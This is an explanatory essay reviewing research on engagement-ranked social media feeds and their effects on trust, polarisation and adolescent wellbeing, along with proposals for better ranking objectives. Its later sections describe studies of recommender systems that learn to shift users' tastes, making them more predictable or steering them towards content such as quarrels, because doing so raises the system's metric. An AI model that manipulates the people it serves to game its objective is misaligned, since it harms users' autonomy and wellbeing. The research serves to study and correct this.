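The Google searchers who learned that advertisements were rarely worth a click had lost a narrow kind of trust, and Google could measure that loss by counting clicks. Broader trust is harder to measure, partly because people use the word "trust" to mean several things.

Someone may trust a platform, expecting its feed to be worth her time and its owner to treat her fairly. She may also trust news organisations and public institutions such as courts, or trust her political opponents to tell the truth and keep to the rules. Researchers usually study trust between opponents through affective polarisation (dislike of the other side). They commonly ask people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and measure the gap, so someone who gives her own party 80 and the other 30 has a gap of 50. This is an imperfect measure of trust, since people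 can dislike a party and still expect its voters to return a lost wallet.

None of the main results below concerns trust in the platform itself. Most concern opponents, or what people see and believe about public affairs.

### Do people react more to unreliable news?

If engagement favours unreliable outlets, a feed that ranks by engagement could give people good reason to trust the news less. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) examined whether engagement favours such outlets, using almost 11 million posts with links to news sites. The posts were mostly from January 2024 and covered seven platforms: X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. The researchers gave each site a quality score between 0 and 1, based on ratings by fact-checkers, journalists and academics, and counted each post's likes and reshares,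 but they did not ask anyone about trust.

On all seven platforms, a user's links to lower-quality sites drew more engagement than the same user's links to higher-quality ones. Across the platforms combined, engagement differed by about 7% between the lowest-quality and highest-quality sites.

Comparing posts by the same user matters because accounts differ enormously. Suppose an account with a million followers links mostly to Reuters and gets 5,000 likes per post, while one with 500 followers links to a conspiracy site and gets ten. The gap in likes is due to the number of followers rather than the appeal of Reuters. Comparing the large account's Reuters links with its own tabloid links removes the effect of follower count, along with the effect of anything else about the author that stays the same, such as wit or politics. It doesn't remove the effect of things that change from post to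 post. The same person may write an angrier comment above a tabloid story, or turn to tabloids for juicier subjects. Users who always link to sites of similar quality have little influence on the estimate, so it depends mainly on people who mix good and bad sources.

High-quality news was still far more common on these platforms and drew much more engagement in total. The gap, which paywalls did not explain, arose more because popular high-quality outlets, such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, performed poorly than because low-quality outlets did especially well.

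The result does not prove what effect a ranking algorithm has. A post's engagement depends on how many people see it and how many of those react, and ranking directly affects only the first. Mastodon shows posts in date order, yet the pattern there was particularly strong. On X, the only platform where the researchers could count views, lower-quality links got more views, but quality was only a fifth as strongly related to views as to engagement. Mosleh and colleagues therefore suggest that the explanation may be users' preferences, for instance for novel, negative or moralising stories.

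A ranking trained on engagement could still learn that preference and magnify it. But a platform could offset an average advantage of 7% with a fairly small penalty for unreliable sites, so experiments are needed to show whether a real feed contains more unreliable news than a chronological one.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known experiment is reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* by Guess and colleagues (2023), part of a large collaboration between academics and Meta. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers gave a random group of consenting American users a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram and left the others with the usual ranking. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor findings, according to the Center for Social Media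 and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

The participants were unusually heavy users. Even those with the chronological feed spent 37% more time a day on the platforms than the average American user. Besides reducing the time they spent, date order changed what they saw:

| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feed | Change with date order | Average share of Instagram feed | Change with date order |
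|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Facebook's usual ranking came with more uncivil content but less content from untrustworthy sources. Facebook also demotes some material for reasons other than engagement, which makes the second result less surprising.

After three months, people with the chronological feed did not differ significantly from the others in affective polarisation, in how far apart they were on issues, or in political knowledge. Less incivility and more untrustworthy content may have had opposite effects that cancelled out. Two related experiments make this less likely, because they changed the feed in other ways and polarisation still didn't change measurably. In one, researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds,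 which reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and political news by more than half. People knew less about the news as a result, since reshares had also brought them a lot of reliable reporting, but they were no less polarised. In the other, researchers reduced posts from politically like-minded sources, which had made up about half of what the median user saw. Neither affective polarisation nor belief in false claims changed measurably.

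### The dispute over the comparison feed

Facebook changed its ranking while the experiment was running. Around the election it introduced 63 "break-glass" measures, temporary emergency changes meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation.

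They used a separate dataset from Meta to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets in the year around the experiment. The share of those views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021. They conclude that the emergency measures may have caused a considerable part of the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds.

In the experiment, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop and were in force throughout the experiment, the ranked feed's share would still have been about 22% lower than the chronological feed's without them. The drop overlapped with only the last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks, which would make the correction smaller. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy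 sources differently, an unusual amount of election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect, and the public does not know when most of the 63 changes began.

Guess and colleagues published a reply in *Science* alongside the criticism, Courthouse News reported. They had already acknowledged in their original paper that the results might have been different if they had used another ranking system as the comparison. That caveat is fair, but readers could not have learned from it that the comparison had changed partway through. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the change publicly but that the researchers had not discussed it much.

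The criticism probably doesn't reverse the finding about untrustworthy sources, but it limits the finding about attitudes. The experiment compared date order with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking, so it cannot show that the everyday version has no effect on how people see their opponents. Bagchi and colleagues add that, according to some Facebook employees, the company later withdrew the safeguards to promote growth.

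### Turning X's ranking on and off

Facebook's users had used ranked feeds for years by 2020, and an experiment that switches ranking off for them may miss effects that ranking has already had. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues could test switching ranking on as well as off (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one.

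The table shows the effect of each switch in standard deviations, relative to people who did not switch. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Outcome | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
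| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning the ranking on moved opinions about current issues to the right. For example, the share of people without a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33% to 41%. Turning the ranking off did not move opinions back. That result comes from about 3,800 people, three times as many as the first, so a small sample is unlikely to explain it.

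Gauthier and colleagues came closest to measuring trust in institutions when they asked whether people saw the criminal investigations into Trump as contrary to the rule of law or as an attempt to stop his campaign. But someone can object to a particular prosecution and still trust the courts, and the researchers did not report a general measure of institutional trust.

The study did find a change that could affect trust in news over time. News organisations accounted for 27% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the ranked one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. People may come to learn about the day's events mostly through activists' comments on them.

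The two switches probably had different effects because of the accounts people followed. After switching to the ranked feed, people began to follow more conservative activists. Switching the ranking off would remove its suggestions, but posts from those accounts would still appear in date order. The researchers checked this by looking at people's chronological feeds at the end of the study. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for those who had not.

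Another possible reason is that people who had chosen date order were different to begin with. They were older and better educated, and they used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the groups may also have differed in traits that nobody measured, such as how much they liked to be in control.

The results also don't isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the ranked feed added posts from accounts that users did not follow, and X's owner could change the ranking rules at any time. Even if engagement ranking caused the conservative tilt on X, it might cause a liberal tilt on other platforms. Mosleh and colleagues found that news drew more engagement when its political leaning matched that of most news on the platform.

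Affective polarisation didn't move in either direction. The audit of Twitter in early 2023 had found that posts from the ranked feed made readers feel worse about their opponents right after reading them. That reaction may be too brief or too small to change how someone rates a whole party. However, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports that affective polarisation shifted in ten days when hostile posts were reranked in people's feeds. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, views on current issues may change faster than deeper political identities.

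### Digital media and trust in institutions

Direct measures of trust in news and government come mostly from surveys. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) collected 496 articles published up to September 2021. The great majority of the results on trust linked more use of digital media to less trust, including trust in governments, in the media and in other people. However, a survey of several countries linked more use to more trust in science, and some studies in Central and Eastern Europe linked it to more trust in democracy.

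Most of this evidence cannot separate cause from effect, since people who distrust newspapers may go online for that reason. Only 24 of the articles supported causal claims, and those about trust also found mainly negative effects. In an American field experiment, researchers set people's browsers to open on partisan news sites. The participants' political opinions hardly changed, but their trust in mainstream media fell in the long term. Another study found that broadband access had no effect on trust in other people.

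The review is much weaker evidence about ranking than about digital media in general. Its studies covered everything from having an internet connection to reading particular posts, not all of which involves engagement ranking. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also found few null results and could not rule out that researchers had left others unpublished. Of the 354 associations they examined in detail, only 13 came from preregistered studies.

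Lower trust is not always a loss either. Some of the causal studies found that unrestricted internet access reduced trust in the political system in authoritarian Asian countries. Citizens who learn that their government has lied to them are right to trust it less. A survey that measures only how much people trust doesn't distinguish this justified distrust from unfounded cynicism about an honest election.

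*Social Media Effects on Public Trust in the European Union* (Kiratli, 2023) used a 2019 survey of European citizens and found that heavier social media users trusted the EU less. The link was strongest in regions with fast and widespread internet, particularly among people who trusted social networks and got their EU news from them. In regions with less broadband, people who got EU news from social media tended to trust the EU more. This reversal suggests that ranking alone does not cause the distrust, though feeds and users may also differ between these regions.

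### What short experiments can miss

Tests that change the feed for a small share of users don't change creators' incentives, which matters for trust because politicians and journalists are creators too. If a politician has a million followers and a test moves 5,000 of them to a chronological feed, she still writes for the other 995,000. If insults have worked for her, she will keep using them, and the 5,000 will still read some of them. Any damage to trust from her insults will occur in both groups, so comparing the groups won't reveal it.

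Effects on norms are also hard to measure. A person may learn from years of online quarrels that contempt is a normal way to talk about opponents, and then talk that way with friends who have never used the app. Three calmer months are unlikely to undo that lesson, and the study does not include the friends. The study's timing can hide effects too. In Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers*, Joshua Tucker, one of the 2020 project's leaders, said the results might have been different over two years instead of three months, or in a quieter period when television and radio were not full of the election.

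In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) found that redesigned feeds slightly reduced affective polarisation. They expect a larger effect if a platform adopts such a feed for everyone, because creators would then respond to it.

These are good reasons not to treat a null result as proof that ranking is harmless, but they are not evidence that it does harm. The effects that an individual experiment misses could favour either ranked or chronological feeds. If everyone had a chronological feed, creators would have more reason to post constantly, and publishers of unreliable news might do this more cheaply than newspapers that check their facts. Polarisation and distrust also have causes outside social media, so their rise over the same years does not show that ranking contributed. Someone who claims that ranking has slowly eroded trust needs a prediction that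 could fail, such as that trust will fall faster in places that get a ranked feed earlier.

A stronger test would change the ranking for whole communities, chosen at random from regions or language groups that have little contact with one another, so that creators there would face the new incentives too. Researchers would have to survey trust in news, institutions and opponents separately for several years, and include people who don't use the platform. They would also need a record of every major change to the ranking during that time.

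## How does engagement ranking affect the way people develop?

Development takes years, as changes in trust can, so short tests of a feed reveal little about it. Here, "development" means both the growth of children and adolescents in body, mood and skill, and changes throughout life in a person's ability to form aims, revise them and act on them.

The second sense draws on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen treats development as the growth of people's real freedom to live in ways they have reason to value. What a person could do matters as well as what she does. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat more. Sen also distrusts satisfaction as a measure, because people with few options often learn to want little. Satisfaction with a feed is open to the same doubt,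 since a user may be content because the feed serves her aims or because she has dropped the aims it doesn't serve.

### Sensitive ages

*Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022) analysed British survey data from 2011 to 2018 on 17,409 people aged 10 to 21. The researchers compared each person with themselves over time to set aside lasting differences between people, such as family background and temperament. Their model estimates whether someone who used social media more than usual one year was less satisfied with life than usual the next.

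The table shows the predicted change in life satisfaction, on a seven-point scale, a year after use rises by one step (for instance, from under an hour a day to between one and three hours). Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Age | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.02 | −0.06 |
| 11 | −0.11* | −0.05 |
| 12 | −0.14* | +0.02 |
| 13 | −0.08* | −0.05 |
| 14 | −0.04 | −0.10* |
| 15 | +0.01 | −0.18* |
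| 16 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| 17 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| 18 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 19 | −0.16* | −0.16* |
| 20 | −0.06 | +0.02 |

Orben and colleagues speculate that puberty explains the earlier sensitive ages, since it begins sooner in girls, and that leaving home explains the one at 19. The effects are small, with the significant ones ranging from 0.07 to 0.13 SD. Lower satisfaction also predicted more use a year later, but even more weakly.

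Seven of the 22 estimates are significant, and all seven are negative. Chance alone would produce about one significant result, so the pattern is probably not just noise. The exact boundaries are less certain because the estimates for girls at 13 and 14, for example, differ by less than either one's margin of error. In an earlier paper, *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (2019), Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski called such effects "small at best" and dependent on the method of analysis.

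The study is much better evidence about age than about ranked feeds. Its survey measured how long people spent chatting or interacting with friends through social websites, and early versions named Bebo, Facebook and MySpace. A girl who messaged friends for four hours would count as a heavy user, while one who watched recommended videos all evening might count as a light one. Instagram also switched to engagement ranking well into the survey period.

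### The American cohort

Much of the recent American evidence comes from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which has followed nearly 12,000 children from the age of 9 or 10. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) also examined changes within each child over time. When a child's social media use rose above their usual level, they tended to have more depressive symptoms a year later, but symptoms did not predict later use.

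UCSF's *Yes, Social Media Might Be Making Kids Depressed* (2025) reports that over three years the children's average use rose from 7 to 73 minutes a day and their depressive symptoms rose by 35%. These increases are weak evidence that social media caused the symptoms, because children of this age are getting their first phones and entering puberty at about the same time. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, children who used social media more on average were no more depressed than the others (β = −0.01, 95% interval −0.04 to 0.02). If extra use did lasting harm, heavy users should end up worse off, unless some advantage such as having more friends hides the damage.

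*Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (2025) examined compulsive use rather than hours of use. The researchers grouped 4,285 ABCD children by how their answers to questions about addictive use changed over three annual surveys. Nearly a third showed increasing addictive use of social media or phones from the age of 11. Children whose addictive use of social media increased had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour (95% interval 1.61 to 2.85) compared with those whose use stayed low. Those whose use peaked at a high level had 2.39 times the risk (1.66 to 3.43).

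These effects are much larger than the others but hard to interpret. As with short video, questionnaires about addictive use may partly measure distress and poor self-control, which also raise the risk of suicidal behaviour. The data end in the same year as the last survey of addictive use, so some children may have become distressed before their use became addictive. Compulsive video gaming also predicted suicidal behaviour and thoughts, and had the largest association with symptoms such as anxiety and low mood, at about 0.2 SD. Most games have no engagement-ranked feed, so ranking cannot be the whole explanation.

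Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict any of the outcomes. Weill Cornell Medicine's *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time, Linked to Youth Suicide Risk* states that the study does not prove causation. The children were about 10 at the start, when ABCD participants averaged 7 minutes of social media a day, so the result does not show that three hours a day is harmless at 13.

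Other ABCD results concern thinking and self-control. epocrates' *Social media use in early adolescence linked to small but significant declines in cognitive performance* (2025) describes a study of more than 6,500 children. Those whose use rose to at least three hours a day scored up to 4 or 5 points lower on cognitive tests than those with little or no use, and those who reached about an hour scored 1 or 2 points lower. If the tests used their usual scale, with a standard deviation of 15, the gaps are about 0.3 and 0.1 SD. HealthDay's *Problematic Social Media Use Linked to Worsening of ADHD Symptoms* (2026) reported that increases in parent-rated attention-deficit symptoms followed years of unusually problematic use, particularly among boys.

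The psychologist Chris Ferguson suggests in PsyPost's *Higher social media engagement linked to reduced performance on cognitive assessments* that effects of this size are probably statistical noise. But in samples of several thousand, even a small difference can be too large to attribute to chance. A cause other than social media is a more likely explanation.

### Does social media cause the harm?

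The argument that social media use causes poorer mental health rests on heavier use coming before the symptoms and on rough agreement between studies about the age of greatest risk. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, a study of 1,195 young people in Melbourne, found that using social media for more than two hours a day, rather than less than one, was associated with 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 people a year later. The estimated risks were greatest at 12 and 13, which fits the British results for girls. Dolan (2026), in *Massive analysis of longitudinal data links social media to poorer youth mental health*, reports that a review of longitudinal research also found fairly consistent links between social media and poorer outcomes, including depression and substance use.

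However, a study that followed English pupils through three annual surveys and compared each pupil's own answers over time found little evidence that social media or gaming caused later mental health problems, according to PsyPost's *New large study finds little evidence that social media and gaming cause poor mental health in teens*. Some of the differences also exist before children use screens much. *Prospective Predictors of Adolescent Screen Time and Problematic Screen Use* (Grund and Luciana, 2025) found that urgency, a form of impulsivity, measured at age 9 or 10 predicted screen time at ages 12 to 15.

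Comparing a child with herself over time accounts for stable traits like this one, but not for changes in her life. A girl who falls out with her friends may spend more evenings online and be unhappier a year later, even if her time online did no harm. Orben and colleagues state that their results can be read as causal only if there are no such unmeasured changes, the measures are free of error, and the effect follows the cause by about a year. None of these conditions is very likely to hold exactly.

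In *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (December 2023), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. The later cohort results strengthen the case for a small average harm in early adolescence, but they have the same basic weakness. The average may also hide large differences between children. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use predicts increases in early adolescents' depressive symptoms* found that the strength of children's reactions to comparisons with people who seemed better off, rather than their social media use, predicted increases in depressive symptoms.

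None of these studies isolates the effect of the ranking objective, since the surveys measure total time on an app. The experiments that replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones studied adults. To learn what ranking does to adolescents, researchers would have to randomly assign consenting families to different versions of the same app, keep them there for at least a year and measure sleep, mood and schoolwork. Until then, the evidence on young people can justify concern about social media but cannot show how much a different value function would help.

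### Making users easier to predict

Research on how feeds change people's aims has the opposite weakness, since it examines the recommender's objective closely but mostly uses simulated people. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can become more accurate in two ways. Its predictions can get better, or its users can become easier to predict, because their interests narrow or because people with unusual tastes leave.

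Whether a system learns to make its readers more predictable depends on how engineers train it. A model that learns only from the next click isn't rewarded for how today's article affects the reader next month, so Krueger and colleagues call the incentive "hidden". The incentive can take effect when engineers add an outer loop that trains many copies of the model and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. If one copy happens to make its readers more predictable, it will perform well and the loop will multiply it, although nobody wanted that effect.

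The researchers first tested this with a simple task in which a learner could give up half a point now to gain a full point at the next step. They trained it to maximise only the present reward, so it should never have given up the half point. It almost never did with ordinary training, but it often did with the outer loop.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service in which seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who cared little for the top article came back less often. Adding the outer loop improved accuracy faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. The extra change appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate. Krueger and colleagues emphasise that they built the readers' reactions into the simulation, so the result shows only that a training method can amplify them. They also tried moving the copies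 between separate groups of readers, so that no copy benefited from the readers it had changed. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

Meta searches for good Explore settings by testing them on live users, which resembles the outer loop in some ways. If a setting raised the goal metric by narrowing people's tastes, the search would favour it. This is an inference from the design, and it would matter less if the goal metric fell when people got bored.

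### A worked example

Engineers train some recommenders to maximise engagement over a long period instead of at the next click. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that such systems have a direct incentive to shift users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

A hypothetical user values a repair guide at 5 and a quarrel at 2. After three days of seeing quarrels, she values a quarrel at 8 and a guide at 1. The recommender shows her one post a day for ten days. If it maximises each day's value separately, it shows guides, for a total of 50. If it maximises the ten-day total, it shows quarrels, because three days at 2 and seven at 8 add up to 62. Quarrels give the higher total over any period longer than six days.

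Carroll and colleagues propose a check that engineers could run before release. They would use past data to model how tastes respond to a feed, and then simulate the new recommender. They would value the posts that users chose by three sets of tastes: the current ones, the original ones, and the ones users would have developed with a random feed. The sum of the three becomes the new objective. Suppose a random feed would have left this user's tastes alone:

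| Value of ten posts, judged by | Guides | Quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes on each day | 50 | 62 |
| Her original tastes | 50 | 20 |
| Her tastes after a random feed | 50 | 20 |
| Sum | 150 | 102 |

The recommender now shows guides. The researchers' own simulation, which averaged 1,000 runs, had a similar result:

| Recommender maximises | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by random-feed tastes |
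|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run sum of all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Maximising long-run engagement raised engagement by 31%, but users gained nothing when judged by their original tastes. The new objective corrected this but cut engagement by 30%. The paper describes the loss as slight, but companies that care about fractions of a percent would not see it that way.

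The simulation favours the proposal in several ways. The researchers set it up so that certain tastes made people's choices more predictable, which gave the recommenders something to exploit, and they judged the third recommender by the same sum it was trained to maximise. Real engineers would also have to estimate users' tastes. When the researchers estimated them, they still ranked the recommenders correctly, but they put the second one's total at 8.91 when its true value was 6.33. A company that relied on such estimates would have underestimated the problem.

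Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how often such harmful shifts occur in practice. The closest field evidence probably comes from Gauthier and colleagues, who found that people who switched to X's ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. This shows a change in what people chose to see, but not that X's system gained anything by causing it.

In the simulation, even a recommender that maximised only the next click shifted users' tastes, though less strongly. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add that some harms occur only when the system optimises over a short period. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces users' trust in the platform later, so a system that maximises a longer total is rewarded for avoiding it. Lengthening the period removes that problem but increases the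 reward for slowly changing users' tastes.

### Value capture

Numbers that users can see may also change their aims. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes this in *Value Capture* (2024). A person starts with rich and loosely defined values, enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and then lets that version guide her decisions. For example, someone posts repair guides because she likes helping people, and the platform shows her how many views each one gets. A year later, she chooses subjects by their likely views and considers one guide a failure because it got few views, even though it helped forty owners of a rare boiler.

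This change need not benefit the recommender. Nguyen worries that people stop adjusting their values to their own experience and instead adopt values that an institution designed to be easy to count. In Sen's terms, the woman can still write about rare boilers, but she has lost some of her ability to decide for herself whether that is worth doing.

One objection is that simple measures can help people pursue what they already value. A beginner may learn from view counts which of her explanations people can follow, and an experienced writer may set herself a target because she knows she is lazy. Neither has lost anything if she would ignore the number when it misled her. Value capture is also difficult to detect, because someone who cares only about views may behave exactly like someone who believes that views measure how much she helps people. Nguyen's argument is philosophical and does not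 establish how often likes and follower counts cause value capture.

### By whose standard is a change good?

The check in the worked example penalizes any departure from a user's original or random-feed tastes, which cannot be right in general. If the guides were pop songs and the quarrels were string quartets, with the same numbers, ten days of quartets would look like the start of a musical education, yet the new objective would still reject them by 150 to 102. Somebody therefore has to decide whose tastes count. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues similarly note that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems sinister or welcome, depending on the story.

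Ten guides are worth 50 and ten quarrels 20 when judged by the user's earlier tastes. Judging by earlier tastes protects people from some kinds of manipulation, but it also blocks learning and would preserve cruel outlooks as well as kind ones. It does not always protect the person either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that optimised for his earlier ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

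By her later tastes the order reverses, with quarrels worth 80 and guides 10. There is good reason to trust those later tastes, since people often understand an experience better after having it. But judging by later tastes permits almost any change that leaves the person pleased. If a feed turns a man into a conspiracy theorist, he may be grateful for it. Engagement metrics score each day by that day's tastes, which has a similar flaw. In Carroll and colleagues' version, the man's first conspiracy post scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so converting him raises the total score from the third post onward.

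A third option is to ask what she would want if her tastes had formed under fair conditions, with accurate information, a real choice of material and nobody steering her for their own benefit. This can explain why quartets and quarrels differ despite their identical numbers. She might well have agreed to study music knowing it would change her, but the quarrels changed her without her knowledge. However, nobody can observe the tastes she would have had. A random feed is a poor substitute, because if most available posts are quarrels, most of the feed will be too.

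Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a weakness in every one. Their most cautious proposal allows a recommender only if every self the user could become would prefer it to having no recommender. Suppose a user would see five guides and five quarrels without a recommender, and that her earlier tastes favor guides while her later tastes favor quarrels. Any other mix would be worse by one set of tastes, so the rule allows only the mix she would have seen anyway.

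Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that such a rule would often recommend doing nothing. They start from the view that people always form their preferences partly through interaction with their surroundings, so a system cannot be neutral. They also divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A system should improve the person's well-being within five constraints:

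- **Inner coherence:** it limits conflict between the layers, such as wants that undermine values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person does not come to regret the path she has taken.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences do not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it does not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences.
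- **Empowerment:** when it is unclear what she wants, it keeps her options open.

Combining the constraints is sensible, because each covers a gap in another. Someone misled by a feed may endorse the result, but the feed would still have broken the rule about factual errors. However, Kanwal and Tran propose only a framework and do not test it. They leave open how to measure the layers, how much change to allow and what to compare it with. The choice of comparison largely decides the outcome. They suggest that the comparison in education might be a human tutor, which would permit the quartets, while a comparison with no intervention might forbid them. They also concede that limiting change is the wrong aim when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

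These standards are hardest to apply to adolescents. People expect a 12-year-old girl's tastes to change, so her earlier self has limited authority, and a feed she has used for years will have helped form her later self. Parents and teachers shape children's tastes deliberately, but they usually know the child and can explain what they are trying to do.

The capability approach offers a way to judge the result without choosing between her selves. One can ask whether, at 18, she can do more of the things she might have reason to value, such as reading a long book, playing an instrument or leaving the app for a week without losing her friends. This still requires deciding which abilities matter. Sen declined to give a fixed list and left the choice to public discussion.

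## Can surveys, quality scores and long-term measures correct the objective?

Even if public discussion settled which abilities a feed should help people develop, a recommender would still need a number for each post. Platforms have tried to improve on engagement metrics by asking users how much they valued a post, having raters judge its quality, and checking what happens months later. YouTube has used all three methods.

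### From clicks to satisfaction at YouTube

In early 2011 YouTube's recommender aimed for as many clicks as possible. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) describes how someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. If she tried another video and found the same thing, YouTube would count both clicks as successes.

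On 15 March 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that kept people watching. Views fell by about 20% in a day, but just as many people visited and watch time rose. The change dealt with misleading titles, because a viewer who leaves after five seconds adds almost no watch time. One creator who had quit his job to make videos with misleading titles phoned YouTube to complain that he could no longer pay his mortgage.

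Watch time doesn't show whether people were glad they watched. In *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube treated longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model it may equally be a sign of moreishness. Some creators had lengthened their videos to gain watch time and others had shortened them so that more viewers would finish, and YouTube advised against both. According to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a blog post based on a book by the investor John Doerr, YouTube's leaders then set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which the company reached in October 2016. A company that uses the same measure for its ranking and its main goal is less likely to notice when that measure is wrong.

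YouTube (2021) acknowledges in *On YouTube's recommendation system* that not all watch time is equal. Its engineering head, Cristos Goodrow, recalls staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that YouTube changed its recommendations in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, which it judges by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

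Ratings can distinguish a useful lesson from a late night of random videos, but people can also be very satisfied with a falsehood. Goodrow's example is videos claiming the Earth is flat. Bergen and Shaw mention a political channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Its latest five videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Opponents can also distort ratings by agreeing to dislike a video and give it bad survey answers. Even honest ratings come from people who chose to watch, and they may be a small part of the public that the video affects.

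YouTube overrules satisfaction in some cases. Human evaluators follow published guidelines to judge whether videos are misleading, intolerant or harmful, and a model extends their judgments to the rest of the site. In 2019 YouTube began to demote "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. It reports that in the United States, the time people spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to then fell by 70%. This helps with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but someone has to decide what counts as quality. When Bergen and Shaw wrote, YouTube had adopted a metric called "quality watch time" but had not decided how it would work.

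### How a few answers become a ranking term for everyone

Only a small fraction of users see a survey about a given post, and fewer answer it. To use those answers in everyone's feed, engineers train a model on them to predict how users would answer, then add its predictions to the value function.

Surveys should sample users at random, because a small share of users produces most likes and comments. Even in a random sample, though, people choose whether to answer. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* warns that too many surveys make people stop responding, and suggests paying a panel of users for regular answers. The wording of a survey also matters. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe found it hard to get users to give anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. This may be why one YouTube survey offered four favourable options, from "good" to "absolutely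 outstanding", and only one unfavourable one.

The model then learns which features of posts, users and past engagement predict favourable answers. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data and uses them to check the predictions. Once trained, the model can estimate how any user would answer about any post.

In the earlier example, clicks and comments gave the quarrel (A) a score of 0.80 and the guide to taps (B) a score of 0.28. Suppose that this user would call A worthwhile with a probability of 0.30 and B with a probability of 0.80. If w is the weight on that prediction:

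- A scores 0.80 + 0.30w
- B scores 0.28 + 0.80w

B ranks above A once w exceeds 0.52/0.50, or 1.04, so a survey term with about the same weight as a click would be enough to put the guide first.

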